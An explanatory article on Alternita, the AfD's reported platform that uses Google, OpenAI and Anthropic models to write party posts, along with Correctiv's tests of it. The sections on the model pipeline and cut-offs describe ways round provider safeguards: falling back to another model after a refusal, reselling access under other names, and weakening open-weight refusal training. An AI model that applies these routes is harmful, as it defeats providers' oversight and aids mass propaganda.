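# Alternita: the AfD's AI platform for writing social media posts

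## What is Alternita, and what was reported about it in July 2026?

Alternita is a software platform that produces social media posts, press releases and graphics in the style of Alternative für Deutschland (AfD), a far-right party in Germany. It is meant for party members, who enter a message or a news article and get finished material within minutes. The platform runs on commercial language models (AI systems that write text in response to instructions) from the American companies Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The German newsroom Correctiv made the platform public in its investigation *Die Propaganda-KI der AfD* ("The AfD's propaganda AI"), published shortly before the party's national conference in July 2026. Most public knowledge of the platform comes from that one investigation.

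The Irish Times presented Alternita to English-speaking readers under the headline *AI software that generates ‘rage bait’ developed by Germany’s far-right AfD* (2026). Rage bait is online content written to provoke anger so that people react to it and spread it. The label comes from the press. The platform's own advertising, as quoted by the Irish Times, is much blander and offers posts "in five minutes, with your positions, in your style, your branding". According to Ellerton (2026), in *Investigation*, the marketing material also lists a unified political line online as an aim.

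Correctiv used harsher words than the Irish Times. It used both "propaganda" and *Hetze*, which means agitation or incitement against people. These terms overlap with "rage bait" and with each other, but they don't mean the same thing. A press release praising the AfD's tax policy would be propaganda but hardly be rage bait. An infuriating post about parking fees could be rage bait without inciting anyone against a group. The platform makes several kinds of material, so calling it a rage-bait generator is a judgement about what people mainly use it for.

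### The party and the newsroom

Opponents of the euro rescue policy founded the AfD in 2013, and it later made immigration its main issue. It came second in the federal election of February 2025 with about a fifth of the vote. Its co-leaders are Alice Weidel and Tino Chrupalla. The party is strongest in the east, where two states held elections in September 2026. It achieved a record result in Saxony-Anhalt (Ellerton, 2026, *LSVD+: AfD Victory in Saxony-Anhalt Is a Historic Breakthrough*) and won 32 seats in the parliament of Mecklenburg-Vorpommern (Köpsell, 2026, *So völkisch sind die neuen AfD-Abgeordneten in Mecklenburg-Vorpommern*).

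Germany's domestic intelligence service, the Verfassungsschutz, monitors groups it suspects of working against the constitutional order. Its federal and state offices each make their own assessments. The Saxony-Anhalt office classifies the AfD's branch there as right-wing extremist. For the party as a whole, a higher administrative court in Münster upheld the weaker label of "suspected extremist case" in May 2024. The federal office raised the label to "confirmed right-wing extremist" in May 2025 but suspended the new label within days, after the AfD challenged it before the administrative court in Cologne. The status of the federal label has depended on the courts since then.

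None of these labels bans the party, which only the Federal Constitutional Court could do. Köpsell (2026), in *Überblick*, reported that the federal justice minister, Stefanie Hubig, wants to use party emails that hackers published in October 2026 when examining a possible ban, provided they contain evidence of hostility to the constitution. According to Böhmer (2026), in *Zwischen Tarnung und Radikalisierung*, the same emails show how the party tries to keep the intelligence service at a distance, both by expelling people and by managing its image. A tool that lets any member publish in the party's official look could make that harder, or easier if the leadership used it to restrict members' wording.

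Correctiv is a non-profit newsroom, funded partly by donations, that publishes investigations and fact checks. It reports on the AfD often and critically. Its fundraising appeal *42.000 Mutmeter. Gemeinsam* (2026) led with the news that Saxony-Anhalt's parliament had elected an AfD member as its president for the first time.

### The sequence of events

- **Days before 4 July 2026.** Correctiv publishes its investigation, which it lists on the author page of Lilith Wittmann, a software developer known for finding security flaws. Its journalists have had access to Alternita in advance and have tested it. They report that the party plans to present the tool at its conference in Erfurt that weekend.
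- **4 and 5 July.** The AfD meets at the Erfurt trade fair centre, on the dates that Debes (2026), in *Weidel kritisiert Abwertung homosexueller Partnerschaften in AfD*, gave. Delegates confirm Weidel and Chrupalla as leaders while tens of thousands of people protest against the party, as Hantzschmann, Clasmann and colleagues (2026), in *Tausendfacher Protest gegen die AfD*, reported.
- **8 July.** The Irish Times takes up the story for readers abroad and introduces the phrase "rage bait".
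- **14 July.** The American LGBTQ news site TheColu.mn publishes Ellerton's account, which retells Correctiv's findings with most attention to posts against queer people.
- **October.** Hackers put a large archive of AfD emails and documents online, and the party confirms the attack.

It is unclear whether the presentation in Erfurt took place. Correctiv reported only beforehand that it was planned. Four days after the conference opened, the Irish Times described Alternita as new and as central to a new campaign. That would fit a launch in Erfurt, but it would fit equally well if the party had dropped the presentation after Correctiv's article and kept using the software. News reports from the weekend focused instead on the protests, the leadership vote and the party's belief that it was ready to govern, a theme of *Acht Erkenntnisse aus dem AfD-Parteitag* (2026).

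It is also unclear whether the party still offers the platform at the end of 2026. The July coverage shows that the platform worked and that outsiders could get in by posing as members, but not what happened to it after the publicity or whether any of the three model providers cut off access.

The conference took place about two months before the vote in Saxony-Anhalt, and according to Ellerton, Alternita was marketed as a way for members to produce campaign content quickly. The timing and marketing suggest that the party may have wanted it to help local candidates and branches. They seldom have a press officer or a designer, so they would probably benefit most from such software. The election results are not evidence that the software helped, since the AfD was already strong in the east.

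### Who owns the platform

The two main accounts describe the ownership differently. Correctiv attributed the tool to "eine Firma des AfD-Bundesvorstands", a company of the AfD's federal executive, the national board headed by the party's co-leaders. The Irish Times wrote that the AfD had developed the software and that the platform was registered under the name of Hans-Holger Malcomeß, whom it called the party's general secretary.

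Both accounts could be true, since a company needs a managing director and a party board that set one up might well appoint a senior official from headquarters. But "registered" could refer to an entry in the commercial register, a trademark, an internet domain or the legal notice that German websites must carry, and only the first would provide much information about the company behind the product. An official named in a website's legal notice may own nothing. An extract from the commercial register would settle the question by giving the firm's legal form and directors, and the list of shareholders filed with it would show whether the party holds the shares.

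Malcomeß's exact office is also uncertain. German parties commonly have two posts that an English-language newspaper might translate as "general secretary". A *Generalsekretär* is a politician who speaks for the party and runs its campaigns, while a *Bundesgeschäftsführer*, or federal managing director, runs the headquarters and its staff. The AfD has had the second post since its first year, when Frank-Christian Hansel held it. If Malcomeß is the managing director, the registration may be little more than routine administration. It would tie the platform more closely to the party's political strategy if Malcomeß runs its campaigns.

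If Correctiv's account is right, the party's top leadership controls Alternita, rather than a member running it as a private project or an outside agency selling it to a branch. The balance within that leadership shifted during the same weekend. Am Orde (2026), in *AfD-Parteitag in Erfurt*, judged that Weidel had consolidated a power base at the conference and that Chrupalla was its big loser.

The advertising is less clear about the intended customers than the ownership reports would suggest. The phrases "your positions" and "your branding" would suit a product for any organisation, and the slogan as quoted does not mention the AfD. However, Correctiv described graphics in the party's own design, which a general-purpose product would not contain unless somebody had added them. Alternita is most likely a tool made for the AfD with generic advertising copy, though a company could in principle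 offer the same software to friendly parties or associations under other branding.

The platform's cost and number of users are unknown. Somebody presumably pays Google, OpenAI and Anthropic for access to their models, and it could be the company, the party or the members through a subscription. Who pays matters because the account holder has agreed to the model provider's rules.

### The reported link to Alice Weidel's channels

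Weidel is the only prominent user the reports name. Correctiv wrote that the party leader's channels "hängen schon daran", roughly that they are already hooked up to the tool. The Irish Times put it more strongly in a photo caption, citing Correctiv as saying that the software was already in use on Weidel's social media channels.

The German phrase could mean that staff can publish to Weidel's account directly from the platform, or that the software can read her earlier posts and copy their style, in which case nothing may ever have been published through it. "In use" suggests that Alternita had already produced material for her followers. Neither statement identifies a post that the software wrote. The Irish Times was also repeating Correctiv's finding, so the caption does not count as a second confirmation.

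A working link to a party leader's accounts would still be significant, because it would mean that the leadership trusted the software with access to its most valuable channels before the planned presentation to the members. It would also be relevant to a warning that Markus Beckedahl, who heads the Center for Digital Rights and Democracy, gave to Correctiv. According to Ellerton, Beckedahl said that the platform could become the "command center of a bot army", automatically publishing one post per second. The main technical requirement for this is permission to publish on many accounts, which software that only drafts text doesn't have.

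Weidel's case also shows a difficulty with the promise of a unified line. Debes reported on the second day of the Erfurt conference that Weidel, who is gay, had publicly criticised a passage against "sexual deviations" in the election programme of the party's Saxony-Anhalt branch. In Correctiv's tests, Alternita had produced a post warning of a "rainbow dictatorship". Her criticism does not strictly conflict with that post, since a politician can defend same-sex couples and attack queer activism in the same speech. But when the leader and a state branch disagree, someone has to decide which positions the software treats as the party's, and it is not known who does.

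The hacked emails might answer some of these questions. According to Köpsell's *Überblick*, the archive holds about 420,000 emails and 49,000 documents dating from March 2013 to September 2026, so it covers the months around the planned launch. It apparently includes mailboxes from the federal headquarters and Weidel's correspondence. Useful evidence would include invoices from a model provider or a contract with the company. Any such find would need checking, because only part of the archive carries the digital signatures that help verify an email, and a genuine document can still contain false statements.

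## How does the platform turn a news article into finished posts?

Alternita adds material about the party to the member's article or message and sends both to one of the commercial language models, which writes the posts. Alternita then shows the answer in the party's style. The same models also write for schools and insurance companies, so what makes the posts sound like the AfD must come mostly from the added material, the article or the member's requests.

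### How an application uses a language model

A language model has learned patterns from an enormous amount of text and uses them to continue whatever text it receives, a word or part of a word at a time. Further training makes it follow instructions, so that a request to shorten an article produces a shorter article and not an extra paragraph. By default the model retains nothing from one request to the next. If a post should reflect a party's view on rents, that view has to be in the request, unless the model picked it up in training. (For a party as widely covered as the AfD, it will have picked up a good deal.)

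Most people use these models through a chat window such as ChatGPT. A company building its own product uses an API, a paid connection through which its software sends requests to a model and receives the answers. The company opens an account with the model provider and gets a secret key, which its software attaches to every request. The provider runs the model on its computers and bills the account by the amount of text sent and received. A member writing a post in Alternita needs no account with any of the three American companies and may not know which of them generated the text.

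The application can also add a system prompt, a set of standing instructions sent with every request and usually hidden from the user. A handbook from the German publisher dpunkt describes such instructions as a way to set tone, style or perspective from the start. Its example is an instruction to give factual, neutral answers without empty phrases, but a system prompt can call for an indignant tone in the same way.

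Many organisations write posts without special software. *Social Media-Inhalte mit KI generieren*, a VIBSS guide for sports clubs, recommends ChatGPT and similar tools for captions, event announcements and posts thanking volunteers. A club secretary who follows this advice has to describe the club and the desired tone, or save a description for reuse. An application like Alternita provides the description once for all users, which is presumably how the party hopes to get a unified message from members who have never thought about how to instruct a model.

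### From the upload to the channel

Correctiv saw some of the steps in its tests. Others are claims from the platform's advertising, and the rest are inferences from how such applications normally work.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| The member uploads an article or enters a message | Reported by Correctiv |
| The application adds party positions, personal style and branding | Promised in the advertising; Correctiv reported graphics in the party's design; the method is inferred |
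| A commercial model writes the text | Reported by Correctiv |
| The platform attaches an AI-generated image | Reported by Correctiv; the method is inferred |
| The member asks for changes and gets a new version | Reported by Correctiv |
| The post goes to a social media channel | Correctiv reported a link to Alice Weidel's channels; how publication works is inferred |

Correctiv's journalists uploaded articles on a political topic and asked for posts. According to Ellerton, the system also accepted material from a neo-Nazi publication without an error message, so it apparently does not restrict members to approved sources. At this stage, the application only extracts the plain text from the upload and places it in the request.

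The advertising promises posts that reflect the party's positions and the user's personal style. To convey the positions, developers can paste a summary of the party's programme into the system prompt. They can also store the programme and other documents in a database and have the software add only the passages that match the article. Or they can pay a provider to train a version of its model further on party texts, though this is the least likely option here because they would have to repeat the training for each provider they use. To match the user's style, it is usually enough to include a few of their earlier posts in the request, since models imitate examples well.

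The model then produces a draft within seconds, so the advertised "five minutes" probably includes the time a person takes to upload the article, read the draft and ask for changes. The Irish Times described the process as taking a few clicks.

In at least one test, the platform automatically attached an AI-generated picture to the text. Applications normally do this by having the language model describe a suitable picture and sending the description to a separate image model. The party's logo, colours and typeface more likely come from a fixed template laid over the picture, because an image model may not put the logo in the same place every time.

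Members can ask for a sharper version, and Ellerton reported that the wording grew more provocative as the testers did so. The model stores nothing between requests, so the application has to resend the standing instructions, the article and the previous draft with each new request. Each round therefore starts from a sharper draft than the last, which makes escalation easy and the final wording partly the user's doing.

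The last step is the least certain, but ordinary post generators give some idea of what Alternita could contain. PosterMyWall, a commercial design service, offers templates sized for each network and lets customers schedule posts to Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and Pinterest from one place. Its paid plans include scheduling to multiple accounts. The account holder logs in to the network once and gives the software permission to post, which normally lasts until it expires or the holder withdraws it.

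Nobody has reported whether a person must approve each post before Alternita publishes it. Social networks generally grant software the same permission to post in either case, so the answer depends on how the developers wrote Alternita. With a scheduling function, a member could approve thirty posts in one sitting and not look at them again. Most members may also have no publishing function and copy the text into Facebook themselves.

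### One bus timetable, two posts

It's unclear from the coverage how much of the provocation comes from the system prompt. The Irish Times described the input as "a populist article", and a model that condenses an angry article will usually produce an angry post even if its system prompt is mild. The prompt's effect would be easier to see with a dull article.

Suppose a small local party, the Moorbach Citizens' List, uses an application like this. The town, the party and both posts below are invented. The local newspaper reports that from 13 December the number 12 bus will run every 30 minutes instead of every 20, and that on Fridays and Saturdays the last bus will leave at midnight, an hour later than before. The bus company says the longer gaps are due to a shortage of drivers.

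In the first version, the system prompt asks for a friendly and factual post with the practical details at the top. It adds that the party has campaigned for later buses at weekends and that it holds an open meeting every Thursday. A member uploads the article and types "make a post". The result might be:

> From 13 December, the number 12 bus will run every 30 minutes instead of every 20. The company is short of drivers. But the last bus on Fridays and Saturdays will now leave at midnight, something we have long campaigned for. Does the new timetable work for you? You can tell us at our open meeting on Thursday.

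Now somebody at the party changes the standing instructions. The new system prompt asks for short sentences, a loss in the opening line, somebody to blame and a closing question that readers will want to answer. The member uploads the same article and types the same three words:

> They've cut your bus. From 13 December you'll be standing in the cold for half an hour, and nobody at the bus company bothered to ask you first. Who do they think this timetable is for?

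The post leaves out the midnight buses and the shortage of drivers. It adds a claim that isn't in the article, that nobody asked the passengers, which the model would have supplied because the instructions called for someone to blame. It also presents the longest possible wait, half an hour, as the usual one. A member who hadn't read the article closely might publish the post in good faith.

The member did nothing different the second time. Whoever controls the system prompt can change the tone of every user's posts within a minute, without telling anyone. Nobody has published Alternita's system prompt. It would be the most informative text to have, because it would show whether the developers asked for outrage or the testers had to ask for it themselves.

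### What Correctiv found in the source code

Correctiv examined Alternita's source code as well as its output, and found that the software uses Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude. ChatGPT is OpenAI's own chat product, so the finding presumably refers to the OpenAI models behind it, which other companies can use through the API.

A connection to a named service in the code is much clearer evidence of which model the platform uses than the posts would have been. It is hard to tell from a short text which model wrote it, and a model can output the wrong name when asked what it is.

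How much more the code could show depends on which part of it the journalists saw. A web application normally has one part that runs in the user's browser, where anyone with access can read it, and another that runs on the operator's server, where developers usually keep the system prompt. If Correctiv saw only the browser part, it might have learned the names of the models but little about what happens to a request. Programs also often contain connections that nobody uses any more. The finding is good evidence that the developers connected the platform to all three companies' models, but it doesn't show how much the platform uses each one.

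The model versions are unknown too. Each provider sells several models that differ in price and in how readily they refuse a request, so "Claude" or "Gemini" alone doesn't identify which model the testers were using.

No one has reported how the platform divides the work among the three companies' models. Members might choose a model from a menu, or one model might write posts while another writes press releases. Anthropic has mainly sold models for text and code, so the pictures more likely come from Google, OpenAI or an image service that the reports don't mention. Less innocently, the software might pass a request to a second model when the first one refuses it. Applications commonly have such a fallback for technical failures, and developers could extend it to refusals. Unless Correctiv recorded which model answered, a post from its tests can't be attributed to any one of the three companies.

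The platform could access the models directly or through a reseller. Large cloud companies sell other firms' models, and some intermediaries offer models from many providers through a single account, which is convenient for a small team that wants three providers. The model provider may then see only the intermediary's name and not know that a party's software is sending the requests.

### What the party built and what it rents

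The AfD's side built or commissioned the login, input form, graphic templates and stored positions that members see, as well as the system prompt and any connection to social media accounts. One man quoted by Correctiv called the whole platform "tailor-made for the AfD". That description fits these parts, but the underlying models are the same ones any other paying customer gets.

Training a leading language model takes vast computing power and a large specialist staff, which no German party could afford. But a competent developer could build a basic version of the party's layer in a few weeks, or less with an AI system writing the code. The party therefore depends on outside companies for the language model, and those companies can withdraw it.

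If one of the three companies cut off access, it would disable the key, and Alternita's requests to that company would fail with an error. The developers could redirect the requests to the other two providers, which are already connected, by changing a few settings. They might have to adjust the system prompt, since models respond differently to the same wording, but members might not notice. Even if all three companies cut access at once, the operators could try again through a reseller or under another customer's name. That would be riskier to rely on for a campaign, because they could lose access again at any time.

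The more durable replacement would be an open-weight model. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and some developers of text and image models publish theirs for anyone to download. The party could run such a model on its own or rented computers. No model provider would then see the requests, and nobody could switch off a copy the party had downloaded. Published models come with some training to refuse harmful requests, but someone who has the weights can weaken it with further training.

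The party would have to pay for suitable hardware or find a hosting company willing to take it as a customer, and it would need staff to run the system. The best open-weight models are somewhat behind the best commercial ones, which matters a good deal for difficult programming but very little for a sixty-word post. The templates, stored positions and system prompt could stay the same.

A cut-off would therefore probably delay Alternita rather than end it. The delay could still matter, since a few weeks of repairs in July 2026 would have taken up a good part of the campaign in Saxony-Anhalt. A coordinated cut-off by all three providers would also have done more than a cut-off by one, because the platform is protected only as long as at least one of them keeps the account open.

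## What did Correctiv's tests show, and how far can the report be relied on?

Correctiv's journalists got Alternita to write posts against queer people and immigrants, and to make new posts out of a neo-Nazi text. They posed as AfD members to do this, according to Ellerton, who retold the tests for American readers. The known outputs therefore come from journalists testing the software, not from party members running a campaign. Ellerton's headline says the AfD uses the platform "for Anti-LGBTQ Campaigns", which the tests don't show.

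It is not entirely clear how the journalists got in. Correctiv said it had received access in advance, which could mean that reporters registered under false names or that somebody inside the party gave them a login. Only in the first case would their access show that the operators weren't checking whether new users belonged to the party. Either way, the journalists used the platform before its planned presentation in Erfurt, so members may later have received a version with different instructions or filters.

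The German Press Council's code allows undercover research in individual cases if the information is of particular public interest and journalists can't get it any other way. A party's internal propaganda tool probably meets that standard. The false identity is unlikely to have distorted the results, since the software presumably treats all members' accounts alike, but the requests the journalists typed could have distorted them a good deal.

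### What the platform produced

In one test, Alternita wrote a post warning of a "rainbow dictatorship", a phrase for the idea that queer people and their supporters force their views on everyone else. The platform automatically added an AI-generated picture of a burning rainbow flag.

Ellerton did not report what the journalists had entered, so the phrase may have come from an uploaded article. The picture is more revealing than the text, because the journalists apparently didn't ask for it. A post can criticise queer activism without showing its symbol on fire, and something in the software added that image. But the testers' wording may also have contributed, if it was aggressive enough to influence an image model.

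In another test, the journalists uploaded articles about migration and asked for sharper versions. The wording became more provocative, and the posts eventually called for "immediate and comprehensive remigration" and a "citizenship moratorium". Remigration is a far-right term for the large-scale departure or removal of people of immigrant origin. People who use the term disagree, at least in public, about whether it covers only foreigners without a right to stay or also German citizens. A citizenship moratorium would presumably mean that Germany temporarily stops naturalising people.

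The AfD put the word "remigration" in its programme for the 2025 federal election, so a model with access to the party's positions would probably use it. In that respect, the software may have worked as advertised. The word "comprehensive" and the moratorium could be the model's own additions. A comparison with the party's programmes would show whether the AfD had already made these demands. If it hadn't, the platform was creating new policy for the party, which would be a problem for a product meant to keep members on one political line.

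The journalists also uploaded material from a neo-Nazi publication. Alternita turned it into new posts without blocking the upload or showing an error message. The test is hard to judge because Ellerton didn't name the publication, give the subject of the text or describe the resulting posts. Extremist publications also print ordinary material, such as complaints about electricity prices, and a post based on that might look harmless. Generating posts from a text that denied the Holocaust would be far more serious.

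So the neo-Nazi test mainly shows how the platform treats sources. Either the operators had not installed a filter that recognised this publication, or the filter failed. A party that says it keeps its distance from neo-Nazis would have had a reason to install one, and a list of blocked websites and titles is easy to add. However, such a filter would not stop a member from pasting in the text without its title.

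### What can be concluded from a few posts

The tests show that Alternita could produce such material for somebody with an ordinary login. One example is enough to establish this, however many attempts the journalists needed. The AfD could not refute the finding by repeating a request and getting a milder post, because language models normally generate text with some randomness, so the same request can produce different answers.

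Estimating how often the platform produces such posts requires knowing how many requests the journalists made. Suppose, for illustration, that one request in 20 led to something as extreme as the "rainbow dictatorship" post, and that every request had the same chance of doing so. Journalists who made 30 requests would have had a nearly 80% chance of seeing at least one such post. If the rate were one in 200, their chance would be about 14% with 30 requests but more than 99% with 1,000. The same published example could therefore come from software that writes extreme posts routinely or from software that rarely does.

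Ellerton did not say how many requests were made or whether the models ever refused one. The only statement on refusals concerns the neo-Nazi material and can't be extended to the other tests. Journalists also tend to publish their most striking results, which is reasonable when the aim is to show what a product can do. The posts in the coverage are therefore probably more extreme than the average post from the tests.

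Correctiv's announcement described software that produces finished *Hetze* (incitement) "auf Knopfdruck", at the push of a button. In Ellerton's account of the migration test, the wording became more provocative "on request", which sounds as if the testers made several requests and deliberately steered the output. These descriptions can both be accurate if the first draft was already hostile and the later ones were worse. But someone who read only the announcement would probably picture a user who uploads an article and receives incitement without asking for it, and Ellerton's account of the migration test does not show that.

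It is hard to tell from Correctiv's tests whether Alternita was built to produce outrage or is a general tool that follows its user's requests. The first drafts would help to settle this. If Correctiv saved them, it could show how each post read before anyone asked for a sharper one. It could also have sent the same articles to the same models without Alternita, with a plain request for a party's social media post. Any difference between the two sets of posts would be due to what the AfD's developers had added.

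Screenshots would be good evidence of the wording and the burning flag, but a screenshot of only the final post would omit the requests that led to it. A full record would include the uploaded article and every instruction and draft, with the time of each. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic may have part of this record, depending on how long they keep customers' requests. They would be best placed to confirm the tests independently of Correctiv and the party, and to identify which model wrote each post.

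None of this evidence shows what AfD members publish. They might use the platform mostly for invitations to summer fairs, or they might ask it for worse things than the journalists did. Ellerton wrote that posts made with Alternita generally carry no AI label on social media. The tests described can't have established this, because the testers would have had to find posts that members had made with the platform. The statement more likely rests on how the AfD has handled AI-generated material in general. It may well be true, but it needs evidence other than these tests.

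### One investigation behind all the accounts

As with the report about Weidel's channels, the Irish Times was repeating Correctiv's findings on the tests, and so was Ellerton. Ellerton's quotations from the posts are also translated from German, which may have slightly changed their tone, and even slight changes matter in a dispute over how inflammatory a post is.

Correctiv is not a neutral observer of the AfD, and calls the platform a "Hetz-KI" (incitement AI) in the short text announcing its test. It might choose harsh examples and describe them harshly, but inventing examples or naming a company that had nothing to do with the platform would be much riskier. Germans who believe a publication has spread false facts about them can ask a court for an injunction, often within weeks, and the AfD and its politicians are experienced litigants.

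The claims about the software are also specific. Correctiv named three large American companies, each of which could have denied any involvement. It tied the platform to the party's federal executive, which would know whether this was true. Its finding about the models came from reading the source code, work for which the software developer Lilith Wittmann has a reputation to protect. If these claims were false, the people concerned could disprove them with a document. "Hetze", however, is an assessment, and readers who saw the complete posts might disagree about whether it fits all of them.

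Correctiv is therefore likely to be right that the platform existed, used commercial models and produced the posts described. Any conclusion that depends on how typical those posts were is less certain. A second newsroom with a login could gather better evidence on that in an afternoon if it kept count of its requests.

### The Berlin judgment on the Potsdam report

In March 2026 a court ruled against parts of Correctiv's best-known investigation, which also dealt with the AfD and involved undercover work. The ruling gives critics a more concrete reason for doubt than Correctiv's attitude to the AfD.

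That investigation, *Geheimplan gegen Deutschland* ("Secret plan against Germany"), appeared in January 2024. It described a meeting near Potsdam in November 2023, where Martin Sellner, an Austrian far-right activist, presented ideas for remigration to AfD politicians, wealthy entrepreneurs and right-wing extremists. The report led to some of the largest demonstrations in Germany for years and strengthened calls to ban the AfD.

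The long dispute that followed was mainly about German citizens. Germany can deport foreigners but not its own citizens, so anyone who wanted citizens to leave would have to pressure them, for example with laws that made their lives harder. "They planned to expel citizens" is therefore a different accusation from "they discussed how to make citizens leave", and many readers in 2024 probably understood the first.

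On 17 March 2026 the regional court in Berlin ruled against statements in Correctiv's reporting on the meeting (case 27 O 379/25). The ruling apparently concerned the harsher version, in which there was a plan to expel German citizens. In cases like this, a German court first decides whether readers would understand a statement as a factual claim or an opinion. German law protects opinions broadly. If the statement is a damaging factual claim, the publisher generally has to prove it, and if it can't, the court can forbid it to repeat the statement.

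Such a judgment covers only the statements that a plaintiff has challenged. It doesn't mean that the whole investigation was false or that the Potsdam meeting never happened; participants have confirmed that it did. A regional court is the first instance in these cases, and the losing side can appeal to the Kammergericht, Berlin's higher regional court, normally within a month of receiving the written judgment. It is unclear whether the ruling has become final.

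Correctiv appears to stand by the substance of its report. A year after publication, well before the judgment, it maintained that the central findings remained "unangefochten", or unchallenged. That word was bold, since the same announcement mentioned legal disputes over the report, and it would be harder to defend now. In *Debatte um AfD-Verbot*, a background page updated in September 2026, Correctiv still credits the investigation with giving new momentum to the debate about a ban. It writes there that participants talked about how German citizens with a migration background should also be "gedrängt", pushed or pressured, to leave the country. This is the milder of the two accusations. Correctiv may have chosen the verb with the court in mind, or simply because it thought it the most accurate.

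The judgment is relevant to Alternita because it concerns how Correctiv summed up its evidence. Few people disputed that Sellner had spoken about remigration near Potsdam, but there was disagreement over what the talk amounted to and whether Correctiv had described it more strongly than its evidence allowed. The Alternita report similarly sums up a small number of posts as "finished incitement at the push of a button". The ruling is a good reason to treat Correctiv's summary phrases with some care and to prefer the quoted output where there is any.

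The dispute over Correctiv's Potsdam report is a weaker reason to doubt the output quoted from Alternita. The Potsdam report depended on what people had said in a closed room and what they had meant. Alternita produced text and pictures that the journalists could save. If the AfD disputed a quotation, Correctiv could produce the file and settle the argument much sooner.

In both investigations, the meaning of "remigration" is unclear. Alternita's post called for it to be "comprehensive", but it is unclear from the part quoted whether that would include German citizens. Supporters could read it as a demand to deport people whose asylum claims have failed, while a German citizen with Turkish grandparents could read it as a threat. This vagueness can help the party, which can fall back on the narrower meaning if somebody objects.

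### The AfD's response

Ellerton quoted no reply from the AfD or from Hans-Holger Malcomeß, the party official under whose name the platform is registered, but they may have replied to Correctiv. German newsrooms normally put serious allegations to the people concerned before publication, partly because courts expect it, and a short retelling for foreign readers may well leave out their response.

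The AfD's best defence would probably be that the journalists got what they asked for. The migration test partly supports this, since the testers asked for the sharper versions. The defence is weaker for the burning flag, which the platform added automatically, and for the neo-Nazi text, where the party could have installed a filter against such requests. It would also leave unexplained why the AfD gave its members software that produces such content on request under the party's logo.

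On 8 July 2026, the day the Irish Times published its article, the AfD submitted a parliamentary question about Correctiv's funding. Opposition parties routinely use such questions to get information from a government, and sometimes to put pressure on a critic. The date is consistent with a reaction to the investigation, but the party's hostility to Correctiv is much older. The question is not a response to the journalists' findings, because the AfD does not mention Alternita in it, or confirm or deny anything they found.

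### The leaked emails

No published finding from the AfD emails that hackers released in October 2026 is known to concern Alternita, but the leak could still contain something about it. *Strategien, Kontoauszüge und Adresslisten* (Böhmer, 2026) reported that a group calling itself Hexane put 281 gigabytes of data online. The data includes strategy papers for election campaigns. Wittmann, who knows Alternita well, is on the Correctiv team working through the material and could recognise a reference to the platform.

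A reference to Alternita might be missing from the leak or hard to find. According to the party, the hackers copied only a few mailboxes. A separate company that ran Alternita might have used its own email addresses, in which case its contracts and invoices would be in the leak only if somebody had sent them to one of the copied accounts. The hackers' website shows AI-written summaries, and the original files are available only as a very large download. A search of the website for "Alternita" would therefore miss any email whose summary left the name out. Köpsell wrote in mid-November that journalists were still evaluating the material, and the main findings up to then were about donations, links to right-wing extremists and power struggles within the party.

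Another problem is that fake AfD emails began circulating online after the leak, and politicians fell for some of them (Schurter, 2026, *Nach AfD-Leak*). A screenshot of an email about Alternita would be weak evidence until somebody had found the message in the original archive and compared its details with other records.

The AfD is unlikely to help establish whether the contents of the hacked mailboxes are genuine. It complained that the mailboxes had been "widerrechtlich kopiert" (unlawfully copied), called the hack an attack on the German party system and on democracy, and then said it would not answer press questions about the contents' authenticity. A journalist who found an invoice from one of the model providers would have to confirm it with that provider or with whoever paid it.

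## How does Alternita compare with earlier AI use by the AfD and other parties?

The AfD was publishing AI-generated pictures almost four years before Correctiv reported on Alternita. *Generative AI and the German Far Right* (Hiller and Maristany de las Casas, 2025), a study written for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation that tracks extremism, dates the first known example to August 2022. It appeared on the Facebook page of Norbert Kleinwächter, then a member of the federal parliament. The German press took notice in March 2023, when he posted a generated picture that showed migrants as a threat.

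Nearly everything known about the party's use of AI since then concerns pictures, videos and songs. Generated pictures often have a telltale flaw, such as a hand with six fingers, but a short generated post looks like any other. Press officers in the AfD and every other party may have been writing with ChatGPT since it came out in late 2022 without anyone outside noticing. This limits any comparison with Alternita, because much of what it produces is text.

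### The Brandenburg videos

The AfD's branch in Brandenburg, the state surrounding Berlin, used AI-generated videos in its campaign for the September 2024 state election. One video told viewers that they would decide whether their home town kept its weekly market or drug dealers took over, and whether the trains ran on time or the station became a crime scene. Schmitz reported for the American radio network NPR, in *How Germany's far-right party is using AI-generated videos in its campaigns*, that the Germans in these videos were blond and upright, while the immigrants stood in the shadows in tracksuits and burkas.

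Alisa Schellenberg, a political editor at the newspaper Die Zeit, told Schmitz that the pictures almost carried over the aesthetic of the Nazi era. She also thought they were badly made, and pointed to a woman whose supposed burka was just a yellow cape. The videos still received hundreds of thousands of views. René Springer, the branch's chairman, defended their message in a written statement. He argued that mass immigration was bringing western Germany's crime to the east, and said the party wanted to show voters that they could choose otherwise.

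In January 2025 the media authority for Berlin and Brandenburg ordered the branch to delete one of the videos or keep it from anyone under 16. According to Democracy Reporting International's *The AfD on Facebook* (2025), the authority objected to the video's threatening portrayal of people with dark skin. It would presumably have objected even if the video had used filmed actors. The party called the order censorship and contested it. Within days the branch posted a similar video, in which black men harass German women and deal drugs in parks. It ends with deportees weeping and well-known politicians being arrested or forced to retrain.

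By then the first video had been online for months and had more than 30,000 views on Facebook alone. The second got about 7,600 views on Facebook and over 30,000 on X. These are modest numbers for a state with more than two million voters, though they don't include views of the copies on TikTok and Instagram.

### How much AI material the party published

For the ISD study, Hiller and Maristany de las Casas collected 883 posts with AI-generated pictures, video or sound from 92 far-right accounts. The posts date from April 2023 to November 2024 and come from Facebook, Instagram, X, TikTok and YouTube. The researchers searched manually, starting from a list of official AfD accounts, and looked for clues such as deformed hands and garbled lettering. They also checked individual posts with TrueMedia, a detection service that has since closed.

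More than 350 of the posts, about 40%, came from channels associated with the AfD, mostly the party's main account and Kleinwächter's. The AfD's share of all far-right AI material may be different, because the researchers wanted about 200 posts from each network and began their search with AfD accounts. That is partly why AfD accounts made up half the sample on Facebook, Instagram and X.

A more useful measure is the share of AI material among the AfD's own posts, which from May to October 2024 was 23% on X, 19% on Instagram and 17% on Facebook. The real shares were probably higher, because the researchers could count only the AI material they recognised, and it became harder to recognise as the software improved.

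Posts against migrants made up 28% of the whole sample. They called for remigration, blamed migrants for crime or accused them of living off the welfare state. Another 15% mocked politicians of other parties or attacked the EU. But praise for blond, blue-eyed Germans was also among the five most common themes, so a good deal of the material flattered its audience rather than trying to anger it. Fewer than 2% of the AfD's AI posts had any AI label, and those labels were often in tiny type at the edge of the picture.

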